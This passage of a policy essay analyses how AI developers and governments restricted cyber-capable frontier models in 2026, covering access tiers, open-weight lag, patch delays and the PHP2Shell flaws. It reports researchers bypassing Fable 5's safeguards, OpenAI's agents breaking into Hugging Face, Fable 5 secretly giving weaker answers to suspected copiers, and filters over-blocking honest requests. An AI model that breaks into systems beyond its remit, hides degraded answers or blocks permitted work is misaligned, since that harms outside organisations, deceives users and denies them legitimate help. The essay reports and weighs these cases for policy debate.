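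When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on April 7, it offered its chosen partners and other maintainers of critical software up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It said it wanted to release equally capable models to everyone once it had filters that could block their most dangerous outputs. The independent software developer Willison (2026) supported the decision the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

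Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, only two months later. The same day, it released Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters, but at first only to vetted partners. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

A White House executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary process for companies to show new models to the government before release. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for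 everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that such a narrow finding shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that weaker public models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. If so, the order deprived honest customers of a useful tool but did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, which makes the claim easier to check.

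On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe this as a ban on public release, while OpenAI says it agreed to a request. OpenAI added that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

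Officials let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26. They lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5's customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

Anthropic imposed the next major restriction on itself. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

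Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A law would have an advantage over Anthropic's own pause because a company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and its new shareholders may not tolerate a long wait.

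### How many honest requests do filters block?

Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. Most customers never ask about security or biology, so the share must be much higher among those who do. The figure also doesn't separate criminals from honest users. Suppose the filters interrupt 40 sessions in every 1,000, and one of the 1,000 belongs to an attacker. Even if the filters catch that attacker, the other 39 interrupted sessions belong to honest customers.

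Biology provides a better measure of how restrictions affect legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. It spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with advice from experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August 7 update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in tests. The company had therefore come to judge that Fable 5 could safely answer most of the requests the original filter blocked. Anthropic says that holding the model back until it had a better filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. Even after the update, Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

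When Fable 5 came back on July 1, the new filter that Anthropic had trained after Amazon's report flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

There is less evidence about the benefit. Anthropic's launch announcement gives test results but no count of real attackers detected. In one set of tests, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection, and the model complied with none of them. This shows that the filters can stop direct requests, but not how many attacks they prevented, because a criminal who is refused may give up, use another model or do the work without AI.

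### Defenders, power and allies

Filters turn away some honest users who are defending themselves against an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face asked a leading commercial model for help, but the model's safeguards got in the way. The company then investigated the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Brian Williamson, a technology consultant, describes the incident in an article for CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations. Like Saxe, he concludes that restrictions may do little more than hinder defenders.

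Supporters of restriction can answer that a provider could have relaxed its filters for Hugging Face if it had already verified the company. That works only if the defender has applied for verification before the emergency, and the hospital's one technician probably hasn't. The incident also supports restriction because the attack came from one of OpenAI's own models. If OpenAI had contained the model properly, Hugging Face would have had no attack to investigate.

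The Stimson Center is more concerned about power. If a few companies decide who may use the best models and which questions those models will answer, everyone else has to trust them. Fable 5 gave people a reason for distrust because, at launch, it secretly gave weaker answers to users suspected of trying to copy its abilities. Anthropic apologised within days and made the limit visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

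Officials can abuse restrictions too. The Stimson Center notes that the government's crackdown followed a public dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, so some people suspected a political motive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins add that rules made up during a crisis may reward companies for good relations with the government, or for hiding what their models can do. They recommend building up a civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before intelligence agencies take over testing by default.

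Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, with nearly the same access as employees. These measures would make it harder for companies to hide restrictions and for officials to punish a company they dislike. They wouldn't do much to increase the small number of AI companies, and might reduce it, since a large company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a new one. Open-weight developers would have the most trouble, because users can remove a model's safeguards after its release. The Stimson Center opposes long-term restriction for these reasons but concedes that holding Mythos back temporarily may have been right.

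The June order also worried America's allies. A hospital in Toronto that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren writes that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about the danger of depending on American models. Allies who lose trust in American models may choose Chinese ones. They may also be slower to repair their systems, which matters to the United States because its military bases in countries such as Japan use local power and water.

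Ferren wants AI companies and the government to decide together, openly and consistently, when to restrict a model. His criticism applies most strongly to an order that excludes people by nationality and takes effect without warning. A published filter that treats a Canadian hospital the same as an American one would damage trust less, although the Canadian hospital would still depend on a foreign company not to change it.

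## Restricting models temporarily to give defenders time

The June order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Toner objects to restrictions with no end date. In her reply to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, she accepts most of their account of the danger but rejects their remedy.

### Why a permanent restriction gets harder to keep

As AI advances, training the world's best model gets more expensive because each new leading model uses more computing power than the last. But once somebody has reached a given level of performance, matching it gets much cheaper.

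Toner therefore distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can watch a few enormous data centres. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Policies against misuse mostly have fixed-capability targets, because smallpox remains just as deadly when better models come out. As models with that ability get cheaper, a government has to watch more and more people.

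Toner shows where this leads by imagining that advances in nuclear technology kept reducing the uranium needed for a bomb. At first, inspectors could track large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Inspections would become both more invasive and less effective. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of AI chips to uranium therefore works better for frontier models. Export controls can reduce the number of countries able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

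Toner thinks that ending the argument there, as some supporters of open models do, leaves the original problem unsolved, because attackers will still get the capability. Her answer is the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do.

Developers can make a buffer last longer by keeping leading models private and delaying open-weight equivalents. They can also start it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner thought such tests had already given governments enough warning to start preparing for novices who use AI to create known pathogens. But developers' forecasts can be too low. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,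 acknowledges that the break-in at Hugging Face showed the company had underestimated what its models could do to real systems.

Toner gives examples of how to use the time, though she stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Much of the work she describes does not require AI. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, and could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for pathogens, they could pay for broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpile protective equipment.

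Toner also considers the idea that defenders will be safe as long as they have a newer model than the attackers, because the newer model could find and repair whatever the older one might exploit. She thinks this can work to some extent, but only as one part of the preparation. The hospital's technician, for example, would still have had to install the repair.

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat might leave defenders too little time, or require changes that infrastructure operators can't make. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in public hands much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning.

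She still prefers this approach to indefinite restriction, and suspects that many of her opponents do too. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, they often turn out to want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders time to adapt. Many of them are at least as worried about losing control of AI, a danger her argument doesn't cover.

### Who gets in first, and on what terms

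AI companies have tried to use the buffer by giving capable models to vetted defenders while withholding them from the public, an approach called selective access. Anthropic started doing this in April, when it offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged the project with a separate programme for security professionals on October 6. OpenAI launched its equivalent, Daybreak, in May. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak gained two tiers in August, days after OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, because of the hacking abilities it had shown in safety tests.

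| Tier | Who can join | What members can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigate break-ins, take malicious software apart, confirm flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also stage authorised attacks, but not deploy ransomware or damage physical systems |
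| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Work with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Use general-purpose models without their usual cybersecurity guardrails |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved defenders doing more advanced work | Use specialised models to confirm exploits and research flaws |

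Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within days, while Red Team Access takes a few weeks. The US government helps review applicants for Specialized Access. Members must let Anthropic keep their data so it can check for misuse. OpenAI also checks identities and monitors use, and since September it has required individual members to log in with a physical security key, according to The National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*.

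These checks matter because the upper tiers have few other safeguards. In Anthropic's tests with simulated multi-stage attacks, the public model refused at the first prompt every time, and Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none and completed 34, as many as a model with no safeguards. A criminal who took over a Red Team member's account would therefore get nearly everything Anthropic withholds from the public.

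OpenAI's most restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work. OpenAI released it on November 5 to selected Daybreak Red customers and rated its cybersecurity abilities "Critical", according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). The previous specialised model had a lower rating, "High". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend access to every Daybreak Red customer.

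The gap between the tiers is wide. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes a test built on flaws in three widely used programs. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. GPT-6 Cyber also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same tools. OpenAI sent Linux's developers 304 of the most serious results with proposed fixes. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious new flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, has begun releasing fixes.

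### What the early access has fixed

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Some partners later reported a total of 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, but fewer than half of those partners said how many they had patched.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings there on November 2, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls this damning. But the ledger probably misses some repairs. By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed patches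 for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme offers maintainers a tested repair along with the report of a flaw. OpenAI's *Daybreak* page lists 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The programme is much smaller than Anthropic's, but the acceptance rate suggests that maintainers will take help when the repair has already been written and tested.

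In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers already had much of what Anthropic was holding back, and the restriction gained defenders little time. Writing exploits is a separate skill, however, and OpenAI's Linux results suggest that models differ a good deal at it.

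### The "defender's window"

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that the world was in a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. In an accompanying blueprint, OpenAI describes the defenders' advantage as "meaningful but potentially temporary" and asks governments to require AI developers, the companies that host models and the organisations that use them to secure their own systems. It also calls for money to fix old problems such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance.

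OpenAI's window differs slightly from Toner's buffer, which is the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones. *Defense Factory* defines the window in a diagram as the gap between the defences organisations have installed and the abilities of widely available models. The diagram's curves are illustrative, not measured. If defenders don't use the buffer, the window can close even while the buffer stays the same length, because attackers' tools keep improving and a hospital's defences don't. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea, since it sells the models it wants defenders to use.

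O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies a head start. But those companies depend on open-source software, much of it maintained by independent developers who can't afford corporate security contracts. If these developers don't get the model, they face automated discovery of flaws without the means large companies have to deal with it.

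The companies have answered part of this objection. Open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and OpenAI announced support for organisations with few resources in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, and maintainers, local governments, community banks and infrastructure operators can register their interest.

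Access still leaves maintainers with a lot of work. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports to projects that opt in, without a person checking them first. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor flaws, and nine were still waiting. Someone had to read the rejected reports too, and a maintainer who works on a project at weekends could easily spend the whole restriction period reading reports.

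The small hospital would qualify for Defense Access, but its technician may not have time to learn to use it. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI plans to reach such places through security contractors and other intermediaries. Using intermediaries makes access more useful, but a criminal who breaks into one contractor might then get into many hospitals' systems.

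### How far behind are open-weight models?

Selective access can protect a hospital only until attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. The simplest way to measure this delay is to count the months between a closed model reaching a certain test score and an open-weight model matching it. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The models behind that estimate are now old. Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent estimate of a few months is for capabilities in general.

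Measured estimates of how long open-weight models take to match restricted ones in cybersecurity are hard to find for 2026, and the best evidence comes from one pair of models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has reached the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. His account places the release of GLM-5.3's weights around the start of September, which implies a lag of about five months. The full lag is a little longer because Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before announcing it. This is a single comparison, so another model might take much more or much less time to match.

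Lambert was mainly concerned with whether the lag had mattered. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected cyberattacks to accelerate but did not expect a sudden change in the level of risk. He noted that little seemed to have happened in the month or so since GLM-5.3 came out, and argued that people who had forecast crippling attacks were about to be proved wrong.

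A run of critical flaws then emerged in widely used software, including the code-hosting platform GitLab, in what some people called "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. But he noted that the chaos had so far been confined to organisations running large digital services, and that public infrastructure was still working. He also cited an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced an attack on Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the right website, so finding an exploit is only one step towards doing harm.

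VulnCheck's figures give Lambert some support. By November, attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But software companies had had five months to look for flaws with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, so his evidence of a quiet September doesn't show what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April. Few repairs have been confirmed, though, which makes it less likely that this preparation is the only reason September was quiet.

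### Improvements that don't need a new model

The lag between models may overstate how much time defenders have, because attackers can also get more out of a model they already have. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main sources.

One way for a weaker model to match a stronger one is to use more computing power while working on a problem, which lets it reason for longer or try many answers. A small open-weight Qwen model matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new method to combine its attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2, also open-weight, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

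Capability also comes from the software around the model. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such system to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out attacks. Once people know how to build such a system, the method spreads freely, even if the original model stays private.

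Specialised data can also make a model more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computing power would have. They list undisclosed software flaws among the assets that could make a model more dangerous. A selective-access programme produces this kind of data, so someone who stole its list of unrepaired flaws might not need a better model.

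Defenders can use all these methods too, but a group with good tools may shorten a five-month lag that an AI provider is counting on.

Temporarily restricting the most capable models doesn't stop some attackers, because they can do harm with weaker ones. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that even mid-tier systems can give criminals a meaningful advantage. The scammer who cloned the grandson's voice needed only a tool that was already widely available, so withholding GPT-6 Cyber does nothing to protect the pensioner from that kind of fraud.

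### How long a target stays exposed

Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears L months after a closed model, and a target needs H months to harden itself against what the model can do. If the target starts work the day the closed model appears, it remains exposed for H minus L months, or not at all if H is smaller than L.

The table uses lags of 5 months, from Lambert's comparison, and 22 months, the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range. The hardening times are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

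| Target | Assumed H | Exposure if L is 5 | Exposure if L is 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser maker with automatic updates | 3 months | None | None |
| Small hospital | 12 months | 7 months | None |
| Utility with old industrial equipment | 36 months | 31 months | 14 months |

The same buffer therefore gives the browser maker ample time but makes almost no difference to the utility. If the hospital begins work only when the open-weight model comes out, in month 5, it gains nothing from the buffer and is exposed for the full 12 months.

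If AI companies could postpone the open-weight equivalent by another two months, the hospital's exposure would fall from seven months to five. But if the same restriction kept the model from the people who maintain the hospital's software, and slowed their repairs by three months, its exposure would rise to eight. Selective access aims to lengthen the lag without slowing repairs, so it matters a great deal who gets access. Non-model gains increase the hospital's exposure, as a shorter lag would. If better tools let attackers attack two months earlier, it is exposed for nine months instead of seven.

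The hospital may be exposed without being harmed, because attackers may never target it. It also gets safer with each repair rather than all at once in month 12. But a well-funded attacker may get past a closed model's safeguards, or steal its weights, well before month 5.

AI companies also keep releasing better models. Suppose a jump as large as Mythos comes every six months, and the hospital needs 12 months to harden its systems against each one, but can work on several at once. If open-weight models match each jump five months later, the first period of exposure runs from month 5 to month 12 and the next begins in month 11, so the hospital is never fully protected from month 5 onwards. Delaying every open-weight equivalent by two more months would give it one safe month in every six. Cutting its hardening time to five months would remove the exposure even without that delay.

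## How fast targets can be hardened

The exposure calculation assumed that the hospital needed 12 months to protect itself, but real hardening times vary widely. In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies warned that businesses had months rather than years to prepare, and called for a response from whole organisations and from society (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*). An organisation can approve a bigger security budget within months, but installing a repair on every machine that needs it may take longer.

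### Where repairs get held up

A flaw goes through five steps before it stops being dangerous. Someone finds it and reports it to the software's maintainers, who write a fix and release it. Then every operator has to install it.

AI has sped up finding flaws more than any other step in hardening, but it also helps write fixes. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested repairs along with the Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

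Reports of security flaws still have to wait for people to check them. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles security for PHP, a programming language that runs on most of the world's web servers. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, explains that the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the flaw.

A fix can also be delayed because the people who receive a report don't believe it. In April 2026, cPanel, which makes a program for managing web servers, fixed a flaw in the program's login system. The fix came only about 28 hours after the report was confirmed, according to cPanel's *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). But Patch Day Alert, a security blog, relays a report that someone had told cPanel's parent company about the flaw two weeks earlier, and that cPanel at first replied that nothing was wrong.

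Even when everyone accepts that a flaw exists, maintainers have to agree on how to repair it without breaking other people's software. An AI model can draft a repair in minutes, but it can't settle disagreements over which repair to use. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, blames consensus-based decisions and a shortage of specialists for months of delay on one flaw.

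A finished fix then waits for a release. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes on one day a month. Mozilla adds fixes to Firefox's public source code before sending them to users. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days for the 18 fixes that Anthropic's researchers studied. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates. The time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on users' machines is called the patch gap.

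Installation is usually the slowest step. A fix can crash the system it protects, and many fixes require downtime, so IT staff often test them first, as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains. Even Windows Autopatch, a largely automatic service that updates companies' computers, typically needs seven days to offer a fix to 90% of them and forces a restart only on day 11.

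The best figures for ordinary organisations come from the telecoms company Verizon, which analyses tens of thousands of security incidents every year. In its 2026 report, the median time to fully patch a flaw that attackers were already using rose from 32 days to 43, according to the security blog Hive Security (2026). Organisations fully patched only 26% of such flaws, down from 38% the year before. The median probably understates how long organisations take, because it leaves out flaws that are never patched. The technician in the invented hospital case, who hadn't installed a fix after nine days, wasn't slow by this standard.

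AI may have had little to do with that decline. Verizon's data cover November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), so they end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Verizon's researchers think exploited flaws became the most common way into a network more because organisations couldn't keep up with patching than because AI helped attackers, though they expect new models to make matters worse (CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*). Organisations also had more to patch, as the number of flaws on the US government's must-patch list increased significantly (Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch*).

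Finding flaws faster can lengthen the queue of fixes waiting to be installed. If a company's suppliers publish ten fixes a month and the company installs each one after 43 days, about 14 are waiting at any moment. If AI doubles the supply of fixes and the company still takes 43 days to install each one, about 29 are waiting. Attackers can use each waiting fix to find a flaw that fewer people knew about before the fix was published.

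### How quickly attackers use a published fix

Comparing software before and after a fix shows where the flaw was. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take an expert days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 published flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the fix that would have stopped it.

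To see how much AI shortens this work, Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models the 18 Firefox fixes and 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits for Firefox, the first in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla would have released the repaired browser. It also produced eight for Windows, which cost about $2,000 each on average. It finished all eight in less time than Autopatch would have taken to deliver the first update.

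The tests left out much of what a real attack requires. The Firefox exploits worked against one component running on its own, without the rest of the browser's protections, and the Windows exploits required the attacker to already have an ordinary account on the machine. A criminal would also have to choose targets, reach them and avoid detection.

Real attacks in 2026 have nevertheless come quickly. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress, the website-building program, that let anyone take over a site with one anonymous request. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports two cases involving smaller programming tools, Marimo and Langflow.

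| Software | When the first reported attack or attempt came |
| --- | --- |
| cPanel | About two months before the fix |
| PHP | Four days before the fix |
| WordPress | About 90 minutes after the fix |
| Marimo | 9 hours 41 minutes after the flaw became public |
| Langflow | 20 hours after the flaw became public |

These cases made the news because they were unusual, and attackers never use most published flaws. But an organisation can't predict which flaws attackers will pick, and a repair time of 43 days is far too slow for any of these five. How much AI contributed to the attacks is unclear.

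For cPanel and PHP, even installing the patches instantly would have been too late to stop the earliest attackers. Quick containment helps more in such cases. Patch Day Alert reports that within hours of cPanel's announcement, several large hosting companies blocked the network ports that attackers needed. A company can block a port with one change, and doing so protected customers who hadn't yet heard of the flaw.

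### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Anthropic could still control who used Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI tested whether an attacker could do similar work with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert considers equal to Mythos Preview. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information that was public when Mozilla released that version. The model had up to 48 hours to attack the browser, using fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

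It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack let a web page take files from a visitor's computer, which could include saved passwords. Computing cost about $1,000 per version, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model blocked the work, although the researchers' requests looked much like a real attacker's apart from being described as a security exercise.

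The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would also have to do some of this preparation, although a group that had done it once could reuse it against each new version of Firefox.

The six successes were also not fully independent, because the versions came out within six weeks and shared most of their code. The attacks on the most recent versions needed a second flaw that Mozilla didn't know about. Epoch AI reported it, Mozilla fixed it on October 27, and the researchers expect the fix to make later attacks of the same kind harder. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues warn against concluding that Chrome is safe, since a stronger model or better instructions might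 succeed.

The experiment still weakens the case for relying on selective access alone. Programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak help defenders produce more fixes, and each fix that sits in public code before release is now useful to anyone who can run an open-weight model. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Mozilla had described its security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention, but that GLM-5.3 recognised them anyway.

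Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, shortening the wait before release, and publishing fixes separately if attackers could combine the flaws. Software makers can do all this without their users' help. Secrecy may not last, though, because models are getting better at reading finished programs whose source code is unpublished. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits came from such programs.

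### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs about 70% of websites, so many people expected a disaster.

Auditors examined PHP in 2024, and one of its developers noticed the underlying problem then, but nobody could show how to exploit it and work on a fix stalled. Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026), named after the two flaws, reports that the security firm Calif began an audit on July 30, 2026, under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. Calif reported the first flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause. Within four days, Calif had a working exploit and PHP's developers had confirmed it.

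AI-assisted researchers went from starting an audit to proving the danger in about two weeks. The public fix took another nine and a half weeks. The researchers and the PHP Foundation spent part of that time protecting the largest targets first. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, describes how they secretly coordinated with the biggest web hosts so that the hosts could install the fixes before attackers learned what to look for.

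The details stayed secret until they leaked a day before the release, The Hacker News reported, and the PHP project brought its announcement forward from October 22. Some websites went into maintenance mode, apparently as a precaution, according to reports collected in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026). In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. DreamHost, a large hosting company, updated its entire network. Other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

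By October 26, decoy servers run by one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts to use the flaws, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that attackers had broken into another researcher's decoys, which he had deliberately made easy to attack. Nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation, and there was no sign of mass exploitation.

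The difficulty of exploiting the flaws explains this result better than the fixes do. A great many servers didn't have the fixes yet, and if patching had been the main protection, attackers should have been breaking into those servers in large numbers. Adrian Sanabria, a security specialist, wrote that "we lucked out" because the exploits in public circulation didn't seem to work, while the researchers who had working ones kept them private. By contrast, WordPress's flaw in July took only one request to exploit, and attackers were using it before most site owners had read the warning.

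The danger was still real. The security firm Trail of Bits had an exploit that its chief executive said worked on standard, busy servers. If somebody had published it on the first day, taking sites offline would have looked prudent.

October 26 was also too early to judge. Tsai quotes a later report from the security firm Dream, which on October 25 had found traces of an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign. The attackers had taken full control of 25 servers, including some in an environment linked to the US government. Tsai also cites Amazon's discovery of an attempt to exploit the flaw on one of its decoys on October 17, four days before the fixes came out. Amazon couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system. Skilled attackers may therefore have known about the flaw while defenders were still keeping it secret. Small,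 careful campaigns produce few reports, so a lack of reports is better evidence against mass attacks than against espionage.

The case does support one claim made for hardening. Defenders used AI to find a dangerous flaw in old software, and the largest hosts were safe before most criminals could exploit the flaw. The case can't show whether the same process would work for a flaw that was easy to exploit, or for ten such flaws in the same month.

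It also adds to the backlog. Maintainers of other old software have presumably set aside flaws because nobody could exploit them. They may now need to review those flaws, since a 2024 judgement about what attackers could do is out of date.

### The price of hurrying

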